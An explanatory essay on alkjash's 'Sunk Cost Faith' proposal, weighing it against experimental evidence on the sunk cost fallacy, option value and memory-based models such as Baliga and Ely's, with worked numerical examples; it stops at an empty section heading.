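# Sunk Cost Faith: alkjash's case for keeping to your past self's plans

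## The 2018 post and the fallacy it defends

Sunk Cost Faith is the policy of following through on a plan even after it has lost its appeal, trusting that your past self decided well. It is meant for people who abandon too many of their projects. The pseudonymous writer alkjash proposed it in *Day 8*, a post of 5 February 2018 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and decision-making. The name plays on the sunk cost fallacy, a mistake that economics teachers warn against. alkjash thinks the mistake can be useful, and that people who train themselves out of it too early finish nothing.

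A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. Someone commits the sunk cost fallacy by continuing because of what they have spent, when the remaining costs exceed the remaining benefits. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) gives an example adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. A man wins a football ticket in a radio contest and persuades a friend to buy one for $12. Then a blizzard starts. The winner decides to stay at home, but the friend wants to go to avoid wasting the $12. Suppose the game is worth $20 to the friend and three hours in the snow are as bad as losing $30. The $12 is gone either way, so going leaves the friend $10 worse off than staying at home.

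The same story holds an exact test for the fallacy. Take two people who face the same remaining costs and benefits, one of whom bought the ticket while the other got it as a gift. Only a difference between their choices shows the fallacy. A buyer who trudges through the snow proves nothing alone, since some people just love football. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, write a similar test as an inequality. Let P(r) be the probability that a person picks an option after sinking an amount r into it. The person shows a sunk cost effect if P(r) > P(0), provided that r does not itself change what the option is worth to them. The proviso matters. Years of practice make playing the violin more enjoyable, so a trained violinist who keeps playing is making no mistake. (They reserve the word "fallacy" for someone who also wrongly believes the chosen option is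 the better one.)

### How strong is the evidence?

The best-known field evidence comes from Arkes and Blumer, who studied the first 60 people to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater for 1982–83. The seller charged each person $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8, in random order, and explained the discounts as a promotion. The researchers dropped six people who were buying as couples, then counted colour-coded ticket stubs after each play.

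| Price paid | Buyers | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, the full-price buyers used about 0.8 more tickets each than the others. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly. This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. In the overall analysis, attendance differed significantly between the halves of the season but not by price. The first-half differences are significant at the usual 5% level only in one-tailed tests. People who had saved $7 also behaved just like people who had saved $2, which is odd if the price paid caused the difference.

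Two decades later, Friedman, Pommerenke and colleagues (2007) tested for the effect with a computer game in *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy*. Players chose between continuing to dig for treasure on one island and paying to move to another. They stayed longer on islands that had cost more to reach, but the effect was "surprisingly small". Friedman and colleagues also had doubts about the theatre study, in a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*. The significance levels apparently assume that everyone decided independently whether to attend, which would be wrong if friends went together. Friedman and colleagues knew of no replication. They also complain that Arkes and Blumer never explain why they split the season in half. This is slightly unfair, because Arkes and Blumer write that they felt the effect might differ in strength between the halves, though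 that feeling is a weak reason for a split on which the whole result depends.

A further problem is that buyers may take a discount as a sign that the plays are poor. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025), in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, avoided this problem by telling 1,806 online participants the full range of possible entry prices before they bought a ticket to a paid counting task. Paying $2 more made people stay at the task about 1.1 minutes longer, against an average of 13.8 minutes, and the effect was of borderline statistical significance.

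Effort seems to bind people more tightly than money. Ronayne and colleagues had people count letters in blocks of Latin words to earn a lottery with a 10% chance of $10, then made them a surprise offer to swap it for a 20% chance of the same $10. Of the 268 who had earned the worse lottery, 23% kept it. Of 197 who had received it for nothing, 7% did. This is very nearly the bought-or-gift test, and the gap of 16 points is the best evidence here that the fallacy is real. (The groups do not match perfectly, since people who did badly at the counting never reached the choice.)

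Past spending can also push people towards giving up. In a 2025 replication of a classic problem, *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, 90% of participants would buy a ticket after losing $10 in cash, but only 77% would buy another after losing a ticket they had already bought. The show and the ticket price were the same for both groups. So sunk costs are a fairly weak way to motivate people to continue long projects, and sometimes they have the opposite effect.

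Arkes and Blumer also tested whether studying economics reduces the sunk cost effect. They asked students to imagine that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more, and then discovered that both were on the same weekend. About a third of each group chose the more expensive Michigan trip: 20 of 61 economics students who had covered sunk costs in lectures and in their textbook that semester, 19 of 59 psychology students who had studied some economics, and 22 of 61 who had studied none. Arkes and Blumer conclude that general instruction in economics does not lessen the effect.

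The ski question is a poor test of the fallacy, though, as Arkes and Blumer's own data show. In an earlier run with imagined purchases, 33 of 61 students (54%) chose Michigan. In the gift condition, the student in the story had instead won a free trip and could pick either destination, and 44 of 86 (51%) still chose Michigan. The difference is not significant. Perhaps people assume that a $100 trip must be better than a $50 one, whatever they read about enjoyment. The null result for economics students is therefore weaker evidence about the fallacy than it first appears.

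### alkjash's argument

*Day 8* is part of *Hammertime*, a series that alkjash described as thirty days of practice in "instrumental rationality", meaning skill at reaching one's goals rather than at forming true beliefs. Most of the techniques come from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches them at workshops, one of which alkjash had attended. At the end of the first cycle of posts, alkjash listed four reasons for writing the series, in order of importance: to practise writing, to review the CFAR material, to entertain, and to teach. On finishing the series, alkjash decided that the four had mattered equally, and gave the teaching the lowest grade, 50 out of 100. alkjash also left out scientific citations on purpose, believing that most readers could supply them. The post therefore argues from personal experience and does not try to address studies like the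 ones above.

The argument starts from what alkjash calls the "Control Problem" in humans. In AI safety, the control problem is how to keep a machine doing what its makers intended when it is more capable than they are. The human version, which alkjash had been working on since an earlier essay, *The Solitaire Principle*, is how to make long-term plans and habits and stick to them as new information arrives and one's values drift. alkjash proposes the sunk cost fallacy as a "useful first-order solution", a crude fix that solves most of the problem.

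What happens when someone removes the fix? alkjash describes an "uncanny valley", a stretch in which a beginner at rationality gets worse at life before getting better:

1. You make bad, overconfident plans but carry them out anyway, and get a moderate amount done.
2. You learn about the sunk cost fallacy and resolve to drop any project that no longer appeals to you. Your plans are as bad as before, and now you finish none of them.
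3. You conclude that you are not someone who can carry out long projects. Your time horizon shrinks, and eventually you stop planning.

alkjash reports having gone through this personally and believes it is common among LessWrong readers. The damage happens at the second step, and alkjash's main explanation for it is statistical: opinions of a project bounce around, and a quitter needs only one low bounce.

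The idea that learning about the fallacy leads people to drop projects is hard to reconcile with Arkes and Blumer's economics students, who had learned about it and answered just like everyone else. The flaw in the ski question weakens this conflict, as does a distinction made by one of the post's commenters. The commenter says that knowing about the fallacy helps people who find it painful to quit because they have put so much into a project, but gives a respectable excuse to those who already want to quit because the fun part is over. The story alkjash tells is about someone in the second group, eight months into a dull project, whereas a student filling in a questionnaire has nothing to excuse. It is a plausible account of how a true idea could do harm, but only a handful of anecdotes support it.

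alkjash concludes from the valley that people should not cure themselves of the fallacy until they can make robust plans, and that they cannot learn to make robust plans without the data that comes from carrying out bad ones. The post therefore recommends taking up the fallacy again and turning it into faith that your past self made good decisions. alkjash calls this faith because it is "entirely unjustified", so he does not claim that the past self was wiser or better informed. The aim is to become a *diachronic* person, someone who sees themselves as one agent over time and acts on plans spanning months or years. Improving the plans themselves, partly by building in exits, should come only after that. The post ends by challenging readers to convince alkjash that the sunk cost fallacy is "actually just bad".

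One answer to the challenge is that Sunk Cost Faith may not be the fallacy. A commenter gave the example of someone in a foul mood who is about to watch a film. It looks unappealing, but they chose it when calm and distrust their present judgment, so they watch it anyway. The commenter argued that this is reasonable, and would be the fallacy only if they treated a film they had paid for differently from one they had been given. By this test, alkjash's policy mostly avoids the fallacy. Under it, the buyer and the person given the film should both watch it if they had planned to, because the policy depends on the earlier decision and not on the price. alkjash wrote of restoring the fallacy, which is more provocative, but most of the post defends keeping to earlier plans.

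### Reasons to finish that only look like the fallacy

People who seem to be clinging to sunk costs are often just comparing future returns. A commenter who had spent a long time hopping between half-finished projects gave the clearest example. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and is worth 100 when finished, but nothing before then. At the start, it returns 1 per hour. After 50 hours, the remaining 50 hours still bring in the full 100, or 2 per hour. A new 100-hour project would have to be worth more than 200 to justify switching.

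After 200 hours, someone who always switches at the halfway mark has four half-finished projects and no payoff, while someone who finishes each project has two completed projects and a payoff of 200.

The hours already spent affect this calculation only by reducing the work left. The calculation also passes the bought-or-gift test, since someone who inherited the half-finished project would get the same 2 per hour. The commenter thought this way of calculating might make Sunk Cost Faith unnecessary.

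The halfway argument depends on two conditions. First, the value has to come at the end. A blogger who has published half of a series may already have collected half the benefit, in which case the second half returns 1 per hour, like the first. Second, the estimates have to still hold after the first 50 hours. If the finished project now looks worth 40, the remaining hours return 0.8 each and the fresh project is the better choice. The argument is therefore strongest for someone who has merely got bored, and it gives no reason to continue to someone who has found out that the project was a mistake.

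In laboratory questions, this arithmetic can be hard to separate from the fallacy, as in one of Arkes and Blumer's most striking results. They asked people to imagine running a company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar and was 90% finished when a rival brought out a better one. Of 48 people, 41 would pay to finish. When the company had spent nothing and could put $1 million into such a plane, only 10 of 60 would. Arkes and Blumer saw that a $1 million plane might sound shoddy, so they asked again with $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But then the people starting fresh had to spend far more than those who only had to finish. Neither version offered both groups the same plane for the same remaining money. Sunk costs probably explain part of the gap, given how poor the plane's prospects were, but the lower cost of finishing a nearly complete plane may also explain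 part of it.

Finishing a project also teaches skills that can't be learned by starting one. One commenter gave the example of a stage play, where much of the learning comes from putting it on. People who always leave at the 60% mark get very good at the first 60% but don't learn the rest. Another commenter had noticed that most of the enjoyment came in the first 60 to 90% of a project, while almost all the recognition depended on chores in the last few per cent. As a result, this commenter had accumulated unreleased music and unused skills.

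A reputation for finishing things can also justify completing a project that is slightly not worth finishing on its own, because people prefer to work with someone who completes things. This applies only when other people know about the project; someone who abandons a private plan to learn Portuguese loses no one's trust, except perhaps their own.

All of these belong among the remaining benefits, and someone who counts them properly and carries on is not committing the fallacy. The fallacy really is just bad where these benefits are absent, and one commenter named finance and gambling as examples. Holding a losing share longer does not bring it closer to completion, and no colleague thinks better of someone for refusing to sell.

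## Whether passing doubts make people quit good projects

alkjash's statistical argument concerns people who keep re-judging a project and leave it after a single bad verdict. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. While you work on a project, your estimate of its value keeps moving. alkjash compares it to Brownian motion (the jittery path of a speck of pollen in water) that slowly settles on the true value.
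2. Someone who has sworn off the sunk cost fallacy quits the first time the estimate falls below what alkjash calls the Worth It line, the point at which the project only just justifies going on. Call this the first-doubt rule.
3. Over a long project, the estimate will usually dip well below its final level at least once.
4. People who follow the first-doubt rule therefore abandon many projects that would have been worth finishing.

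One low estimate ends the project for good, even after nine weeks of high ones, because a high estimate only keeps you going until the next estimate.

### Bad news and bad moods

A rule that leads you to abandon many good projects can still be sound, because it also gets rid of bad ones. One commenter on the post objected that your estimate should already allow for the chance that things will pick up. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the principle that your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you might hold next month, weighted by their likelihood. If you expected to be more hopeful next month, you would have reason to be more hopeful now.

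Suppose you have ten projects of a kind where four in ten turn out to be worth +1 and the other six −1, so each looks worth −0.2. If you drop all ten, you lose four good projects, as alkjash predicts, but you are 2 better off than if you had finished all ten.

alkjash first replied that valuations fluctuate as information comes in, which the commenter had never denied. The better reply came next. Suppose your mood swings add a large random error to every calculation you make. If you then drop a project whenever the calculation looks bad, you will drop many that were never doomed. This is a different argument. An estimate that falls because a rival has published your idea carries news about the project. An estimate that falls because you slept badly is noise, an error that has nothing to do with the project's real value. The Brownian motion in the post blurs the two together, and the argument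 needs the noise.

The critic answered that you should allow for the noise, and lean towards carrying on if you can't tell how large it is. As with the film chosen in a calmer mood, this is not sunk-cost reasoning, so the remaining disagreement is practical. alkjash thinks that people who try to calculate will do worse than people who follow the crude habit of finishing. The critic worried that someone who deliberately adopts a fallacy may lose the ability to judge how well it works.

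Another commenter, arguing an assigned position, pointed out that you can overestimate a project as easily as underestimate it. A PhD might take eight years and lead to no academic job, or take five and lead to a perfect one. So "stick with it, because it might be better than it looks" is no more logical than "drop it, because it might be worse than it looks". This is correct for a single estimate, but the first-doubt rule applies to a series of them. One estimate that is too low makes you quit for good, whereas after one that is too high you can still quit later.

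### Ten readings of one project

A small example shows how much damage this does. Suppose a good project is worth +1, a bad one is worth −1, and dropping a project is worth 0. You measure a project's value ten times while working on it. Each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2, so a typical error is larger than the value itself.

Each reading of a good project has a 69% chance of being above zero. The chance that all ten are above zero is 0.6915 to the tenth power, or about 2.5%, so someone who follows the first-doubt rule drops 97.5% of their good projects. If they wait and average the ten readings, the standard deviation of the error shrinks from 2 to 2/√10, about 0.63, and only 6% of good projects average below zero.

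| Policy | Good projects dropped | Bad projects dropped | Average gain per project, if half are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit at the first reading below zero | 97.5% | over 99.9% | 0.01 |
| Never quit | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Average all ten readings, then decide | 6% | 94% | 0.44 |

alkjash is right about the first-doubt rule, then, which wastes nearly every good project. But never quitting is no better here, because the bad projects cancel out the good ones. If a fraction p of the projects you begin are good, never quitting earns 2p − 1 per project and the first-doubt rule earns about 0.025p. Never quitting wins only if p is above roughly 0.506. The argument for faith therefore needs a past self who chose well, at least slightly more often than not, and the post offers no evidence of that. To beat averaging, the past self would have to be right about 94% of the time.

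The mistake in the first-doubt rule is ignoring your earlier readings. Suppose the first three are +1 each and the fourth is −2. If you began with even odds, the four together still make it 62% likely that the project is good, but you would quit under the rule.

In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, Gwern quotes an argument that applies the same idea to a cinema ticket. The $10 you paid matters only as evidence that your past self thought the film worth at least that much. Your present self values it at −$5. The average is $2.50, so on this argument you should go. Equal weights make sense only if both estimates are equally reliable, and the person who made the argument adds that what matters is whether new information justifies your present confidence.

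The example makes averaging look better than it is in two ways. First, it ignores the time spent waiting for the readings, though someone who works on a bad project for ten months loses those months. Subtracting 0.04 for each of the ten readings reduces the averager's gain from 0.44 to 0.04. Second, it assumes that the errors are independent, which moods are not. If one long depression affects all ten readings equally, they are no more informative than a single reading, and both the averager and the first-doubter drop 31% of their good projects.

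Averaging also doesn't remove an error that always points the same way. The commenter who separated projects that people hate to drop from projects that they secretly want to drop therefore has the more useful version of alkjash's worry. Suppose the fun part is over, and boredom lowers every reading by 1. The readings of a good project now centre on zero, so someone who averages them drops half of their good projects. Never quitting then beats averaging if more than about two-thirds of the projects are good, a far easier condition to meet than 94%. For a project that you hate to drop, the error points upwards. If it raises every reading by 1, someone who averages keeps half of their bad projects, and more faith would make this worse.

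So Sunk Cost Faith is most convincing for people who choose projects fairly well and then get bored. Even they would do better to correct for the boredom if they could. Someone who knew that boredom lowered every reading by 1 could add it back and return to dropping only 6% of good projects.

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* cites experiments by Bragger and colleagues that cast doubt on whether people in general follow the first-doubt rule. People took longer to give up when feedback about profits was noisier, which is roughly what someone sensibly averaging that feedback would do. alkjash's quitters may be different, since they are acting on a principle they have just learned.

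### Paying to find out

Even when an estimate free of noise falls below the Worth It line, it can be right to continue a little longer to learn something before deciding whether to quit. The critic in the comments overlooked this option value in saying that a rational agent should stop once it expects that the remaining effort won't be worthwhile.

Suppose you have half-built an app and need to put in 1 more unit of work before you can show it to users. Once you have shown it, finishing will be worth +4 if they like it and −6 if they don't, and the two are equally likely. You have three choices:

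- Quit now, which is worth 0.
- Commit to finishing, which is worth −1 + ½(4) + ½(−6) = −2.
- Show it to users and finish only if they like it, which is worth −1 + ½(4) + ½(0) = +1.

Someone who quits at the first doubt because of the −2 misses a gain of 1. Someone practising Sunk Cost Faith finishes regardless and loses 2 on average. The option to quit later is valuable only to someone prepared to use it.

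Option value grows as the possible outcomes spread apart. If finishing were worth +2 or −4, the average would be the same, but showing the app first would be worth 0. With outcomes of +8 or −10, showing it first would be worth +3. McAfee and colleagues (2007), whom Gwern quotes at length, conclude from this that a large loss can be a reason to continue, because it may reveal that the project's returns vary more than you had thought.

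They also describe cases in which people should become more willing to quit as costs mount. In an oil field, for example, each dry well makes the next one less promising. People seem to grasp this. When Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) gave people an oil-drilling scenario, money already spent on dry wells did not make them keep drilling.

### Do people quit too early?

The best experiment on real decisions to quit suggests the opposite of what alkjash worries about. In 2013, the economist Steven Levitt set up a website where people who were stuck on a decision could let a coin toss settle it. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt 2020) reports 22,511 usable tosses in a year. The most popular of the important questions were whether to quit a job (2,186 tosses) and whether to break up with a partner (1,686). Heads generally meant making the change. Levitt surveyed people two months and six months later.

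Many people followed the coin toss. Among those choosing between a change and the status quo, heads raised the share who had made the change within two months by about 25 percentage points, or 11 points for important decisions. Because the toss was random, the heads and tails groups should otherwise have been alike. Levitt could therefore estimate how changing affected the happiness of people swayed by the coin. He divided the difference in happiness between the two groups by the difference in the share who had changed.

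For important decisions, making a change raised happiness after six months by an estimated 2.15 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 0.65. The estimate after two months was 0.55, too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Less important decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, had no clear effect on happiness at either point. If undecided people had been judging without bias, those who made a change should have ended up about as happy as those who didn't. Levitt concludes that people are too cautious about big changes.

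The size of the effect is hard to trust. The gain of 2.15 points comes from scaling up a gap of about 0.24 points between the heads and tails groups. For quitting a job, where the coin swayed only 7% of people, the estimate is a barely believable 5.2 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 2.3. Levitt's participants were mostly young, male and highly educated followers of *Freakonomics*, and the six-month figure for important decisions rests on 2,874 responses from about 8,000 tosses. People who had followed the coin were also somewhat more likely to respond. Levitt used reports from friends and relatives to check whether happy people who got heads were especially likely to respond, and found no sign of this for these decisions.

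The article calls its results "merely suggestive". Levitt made a stronger claim in the publisher's announcement, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), which quotes him saying that "we would all be better off if we did more quitting".

The study is a weaker objection to alkjash than that sentence suggests. "Change" in it often meant starting something, such as a business or a degree, although quitting a job and breaking up were the only important decisions that individually showed a statistically significant gain. Jobs and relationships also don't deliver most of their value at the end, as a novel or a PhD does. Most importantly, Levitt recruited people who were struggling to decide, while someone who quits at the first doubt leaves before there is much of a struggle. People who agonise may well wait too long while those who don't leave too soon. The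 study does undermine any general advice to distrust the urge to quit.

The little evidence available suggests that people who ignore sunk costs do better in life. If ignoring sunk costs made people abandon everything, we would expect them to do worse. Larrick, Nisbett and Morgan (1993), in *Who Uses the Cost-Benefit Rules of Choice?*, tested professors on economic reasoning, including questions about sunk costs. According to *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, those who reasoned more like economists earned higher salaries, even among biologists and humanists. The reasoning may not have caused the higher salaries, though, since Larrick and colleagues also found that it was associated with higher scores on university entrance tests.

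Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) compared adults' scores on seven decision-making tasks, one of them about sunk costs, with a checklist of bad outcomes such as bankruptcy, missed flights and bounced cheques. *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, a guide to the test from the University of British Columbia's Sauder business school, gives a correlation of 0.29 between the overall score and better outcomes. For resistance to sunk costs alone, Gwern gives a correlation of 0.13 after allowing for people's decision-making styles, which amounts to less than 2% of the variation. The checklist is also an awkward measure for this purpose because it counts renting a film and not watching it as a bad outcome, and someone who ignores sunk costs should sometimes do that.

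Gwern doubts that the fallacy does individuals much harm, partly because such results are weak, and finds the well-known field studies no more convincing. Staw and Hoang (1995) found that, even after allowing for performance, American basketball teams gave more playing time to players they had picked early in the draft, with second-round picks playing 552 fewer minutes in their second year than first-round picks. But the study did not show that this made teams lose games, and Camerer and Weber (1999) found a smaller effect when they reanalysed the data. McCarthy and colleagues (1993) followed 1,112 young firms and found that people who had founded their company were more likely to expand it than people who had bought theirs, especially when the market's response was poor, but did not show that the founders lost money by expanding.

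This is a fair complaint about the campaign against sunk costs, but it supports alkjash's case only modestly. If clinging to old projects does little harm, people have less to gain from learning to stop, but it doesn't follow that learning to stop harms them.

Two other results that Gwern reports come closer to showing that. In 1990 Larrick's group briefly trained people in cost-benefit reasoning and later asked which things they had recently paid for and then not used. Trained people listed 1.14 on average and untrained people 0.84, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.10). Braverman and Blumenthal-Barby (2012) asked 389 health care providers whether to continue treating imaginary patients. Prior investment in a treatment made the providers less inclined to continue it, the opposite of the sunk cost effect. So people can overcorrect, at least in imaginary cases. However, neither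 study followed anyone through a long project of their own, where alkjash thinks the damage happens.

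## Whether the past self knew more

Keeping to an old plan would take less faith if your past self had known something that you have since forgotten. This argument comes from other writers, who were mostly thinking about money. alkjash doesn't make it in *Day 8*, but it supports much the same policy.

### What a price can tell you

Nick Szabo's *Proxy measures, sunk costs, and Chesterton's fence* (2012) gives an informal version. Szabo, a computer scientist, starts with proxy measures, which are indirect signs of something hard to observe. Shoppers can't taste an apple before they buy it, so they judge it by its shiny red skin. Cost can likewise be a proxy for value, as with the price of the cinema ticket discussed earlier. Szabo thinks this proxy is useful when you have forgotten why you paid.

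The fence in the title comes from the writer G. K. Chesterton. In his story, a reformer wants to clear away a fence across a road because he can't see the use of it, and a wiser man refuses to let him until he can. Szabo extends this to cases where nobody remembers why the fence was built, arguing that the expense of building it is some evidence that it had a use.

His main example is a concert on the night of a blizzard, after a terrible week. You saved up for the ticket months ago, but now you would rather stay in with hot chocolate. Szabo thinks the right choice depends on what has changed. If you have gone off the band, or bought the ticket on a whim, the price is a poor guide. But if you are just too exhausted to remember why you wanted to go, you will probably enjoy the concert once you are there. You can then use the price in place of the forgotten reasons and weigh it against the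 snow and the hot chocolate. Szabo believes that passing distractions are more common than lasting changes of taste, though he offers no data. He also concedes that counting sunk costs is plainly wrong when you know an investment is hopeless.

In the discussion under the post, Szabo proposed that the poorer your present evidence is, the more weight you should give the past cost. He imagined inheriting remote land from a relative, with a puzzling fence on it. Suppose the fence cost $10,000 to build and will cost $3,000 to maintain, and an investigator would charge $2,900 to find out what it is for. If the fence is worth either $10,000 or nothing to you, maintaining it pays as long as the chance that it is useful exceeds 30%. The investigator is too expensive whatever that chance is. However, the $10,000 is only your relative's valuation, and your relative may have had a use for the fence that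 you don't, such as keeping sheep.

Unlike alkjash's policy, this argument can justify treating a ticket you bought differently from one you were given. The purchase is evidence of an earlier judgment, and someone who was given a ticket has no such evidence. This difference in evidence puts the case outside Ronayne and colleagues' definition of a sunk cost effect.

A reader on LessWrong objected that people usually know more later. In the standard examples of the sunk cost fallacy, someone has just learned that the original decision was a mistake but carries on anyway. Another reader replied that the earlier self may have thought for longer, and cited a maxim that you shouldn't doubt under pressure what you worked out at leisure. The first reader answered that this helps only if you have forgotten your reasoning, which they thought was less likely.

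Both readers have a point, because you can know more than your past self about what has happened since you made a plan, but less about why you made it. On the night of the concert, you know about the blizzard and your past self didn't. That is a reason to lower your old estimate to account for the blizzard, but not to replace it with how you feel tonight. However, one of Szabo's readers suggested that reasons you can't recall may not have been very good, and Szabo accepted that forgetting may signal a real change.

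### Remembering the cost but not the reason

Baliga and Ely (2011), two economists at Northwestern University, turned the same idea into a model in *Mnemonomics*. In it, a project requires two payments. Before making the first, the investor learns its cost, c₁, and estimates what the finished project will be worth, X. Later the investor learns the cost of completion, c₂. Paying it leaves the investor with X − c₁ − c₂, and giving up leaves −c₁. Someone who remembers X should complete the project whenever c₂ is below X. The first payment doesn't affect that decision, as economics teachers say.

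Now suppose the investor remembers c₁ but has forgotten X. This is less odd than it sounds. A property developer has receipts for everything spent on a building, but only memories of why the flats seemed likely to sell. A PhD student knows exactly how many years have gone by. The best remaining rule is to complete the project if

c₂ < E(X | the project was begun at cost c₁),

where the right-hand side is the average value of the projects that the investor would have begun at that cost. A high starting cost puts people off all but the most promising projects, so this average rises with c₁. The more a project cost to begin, the readier a forgetful investor should be to complete it.

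This greater readiness is called the Concorde effect, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding after it was clear it would lose money. Baliga and Ely prove that it follows from forgetting whenever starting costs and values are unrelated. It appears even if the investor didn't expect to forget. The biologists Coleman, Gross and Sargent (1985) had already made a related argument about animals that keep investing in their young, which was that past investment can be a useful guide to present investment, so using it need not be an error.

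Baliga and Ely's experiment used a simple version of the model. A finished project is worth 7 or 12, starting it costs 1 or 6, and completing it costs 1 or 10. The two values in each pair are equally likely, and the three amounts are independent of each other. Which projects should you start?

- **Value 7, starting cost 6:** don't start. Even if completion is cheap, you only break even (7 − 6 − 1 = 0).
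- **Value 12, starting cost 6:** start. Completion costs 5.5 on average, so you expect to gain 0.5.
- **Either value, starting cost 1:** start. You expect to gain at least 2, even if you give up whenever completion costs 10.

Some time later, you have forgotten the value and learn that completion will cost 10. If you paid 6 to start, the value must be 12, because you would have turned down a 7. Completing the project gains you 2. If you paid 1, the value could be 7 or 12, so completing the project gets you 9.5 on average, for an average loss of 0.5. So you should complete the project that cost more to start, although the remaining cost is the same.

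How much does this inference help? At this point you are equally likely to hold a 12 that cost 6, a 12 that cost 1, or a 7 that cost 1.

| What you go by | Projects you complete at a cost of 10 | Average further gain per project |
|---|---|---|
| Only the fact that you started | All | 0.33 |
| The starting cost | Those that cost 6 to start | 0.67 |
| The remembered value | Those worth 12 | 1.33 |

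A forgetful investor who uses the sunk cost does twice as well as one who ignores it and half as well as someone who remembers the value.

### The experiment

To induce forgetting, Baliga and Ely asked 100 MBA students to decide whether to start each of 20 projects before they returned to complete any of them. For each project, the screen showed two numbers and highlighted the true value. At the completion stage, students saw the starting cost and both numbers again, but without the highlight. If the numbers were 7 and 12, students had to remember or infer the value, but if both were 12, they could still see it on the screen. Baliga and Ely paid 20 randomly chosen students according to their results.

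The table gives the share of started projects that students completed when completion cost 10.

| | Paid 1 to start | Paid 6 to start |
|---|---|---|
| Value known (both numbers 12) | 90% (118 of 131) | 58% (46 of 80) |
| Value hidden (one 7, one 12) | 34% (71 of 210) | 43% (40 of 94) |

When the value was hidden, students completed more of the projects that had cost more to start, as the model predicts, but this 9-point gap could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The reversal between the two rows is a firmer result. A higher starting cost made students 33 points less likely to complete a project of known value and 9 points more likely to complete one of hidden value. The difference, calculated from unrounded figures, is 41 points, with a standard error of 9.

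The first row doesn't fit the simple theory. Students who knew the project was worth 12 had no reason to consider the starting cost, so all of them should have paid the remaining 10. Many seem to have added the 6 they had already spent and decided 16 was too much for something worth 12. With a starting cost of 1, the total is 11, which still looks like a good deal. Baliga and Ely call this the pro-rata bias. They suggest it is a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where a large early bill often means more large bills, and that students switched to a different rule because of the memory problem. They admit this explanation goes well beyond their model.

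A later experiment makes the result in the first row less likely to be a fluke. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, also gave people a two-stage investment, and found that the more people had put in at first, the less likely they were to continue. Yet hypothetical scenarios in the same research produced the usual sunk cost effect. People may therefore be more likely to say they would keep investing because of sunk costs than to actually do so.

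The students didn't follow the model closely when the value was hidden, either. They should always have completed the project after paying 6, but they gave up 57% of the time. Students who had never shown the pro-rata bias completed 32% of hidden-value projects after paying 1 and a reported 50% after paying 6 (p = 0.059), although Baliga and Ely's count of 21 out of 44 comes to 48%. The experiment is good evidence that forgetting changes how people treat past costs, but weaker evidence that they draw the inference in the model.

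### When a high past cost is a reason to stop

The students' apparent rule of thumb would be sensible when early costs predict later ones. Suppose you plan to renovate two bathrooms, and each renovation is worth $8,000 to you. You expected to pay $6,000 for each, but the first cost $9,000 because the pipes were rotten. If the second bathroom has the same pipes, it will probably cost $9,000 too, so renovating it wouldn't be worthwhile. The dry oil wells discussed earlier are another example.

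Baliga and Ely extend their model to allow for this by letting high starting costs go with lower long-run profits. A high starting cost is then evidence both that you once thought well of the project and that it is expensive. Either can outweigh the other. In one of their numerical examples, the investor becomes less willing to complete the project as the starting cost rises among small projects, but more willing as it rises among large ones.

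### Where the inference fails

A past cost reveals what you once thought of a project only if you knew the cost when you agreed to it. The bathroom overrun came afterwards, so it doesn't show how much you wanted a new bathroom. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, use this point to argue that lost memories explain only some sunk cost effects. Arkes and Blumer's theatregoers had already asked for season tickets when the seller surprised them with a discount, so the price they paid didn't show how keen they had been.

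Eyster and colleagues also cite Guenzel (2021), who studied companies whose acquisitions became more expensive for outside reasons after they had decided to buy. The extra cost made these companies less willing to sell what they had bought, but the effect was much smaller if the chief executive behind the deal had left. This counts against the memory theory, because a new chief executive would know less about the original reasons and so should rely more on the cost.

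Eyster and colleagues propose instead that people adjust their tastes or beliefs to justify what they have done. A man who paid $100 for a basketball ticket can persuade himself that he loves basketball enough to drive through a snowstorm to the game. If he had paid $100 for a financial option, he would be unlikely to lose another $20 by exercising it, because he couldn't justify the loss by his love of basketball. In this account, he sticks to his plan to avoid admitting a mistake, not because his past self had special knowledge.

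The inference also requires that your past self was selective. In the numerical example, having spent 6 implies a value of 12 only because you would have refused to start something worth 7. If you started everything, having spent 6 would leave the expected value at 9.5, and spending another 10 to finish would lose you 0.5 on average. Finishing is still worthwhile after occasional lapses, as long as you would have wrongly started fewer than two-thirds of the things worth 7. But alkjash's advice is for people who make bad, overconfident plans, and their decision to start something may carry very little information about its value. This argument, like the earlier one about mood, therefore requires fairly good past judgment.

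Years of work are less clear evidence of something's worth than a ticket price, because you do a five-year PhD one year at a time. If you stayed for the third year only because you had already done two, the third year is no further evidence that the degree is worth having, and counting it as evidence would count the same decision twice.

Organisations may offer better examples of forgotten reasons, because their accounts preserve costs better than strategy. Baliga and Ely give the example of Lou Gerstner, who took over IBM in 1993 and continued his predecessor's restructuring. They interpret this as trust in plans based on information he no longer had. But Gerstner said he wanted to see the existing changes carried out before trying alternatives, which suggests at least as strongly that he continued the restructuring to find out whether it worked.

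People can also have a reason to stick with a decision when they haven't lost any information since making it. *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025), an article from IESE Business School, describes work by Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie on people who have to choose without a settled preference. Once they have chosen, keeping to the choice gives them consistency and stability. This is closer to alkjash's position than Szabo's argument is, because it doesn't depend on the past self having known more.

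### Writing the reasons down

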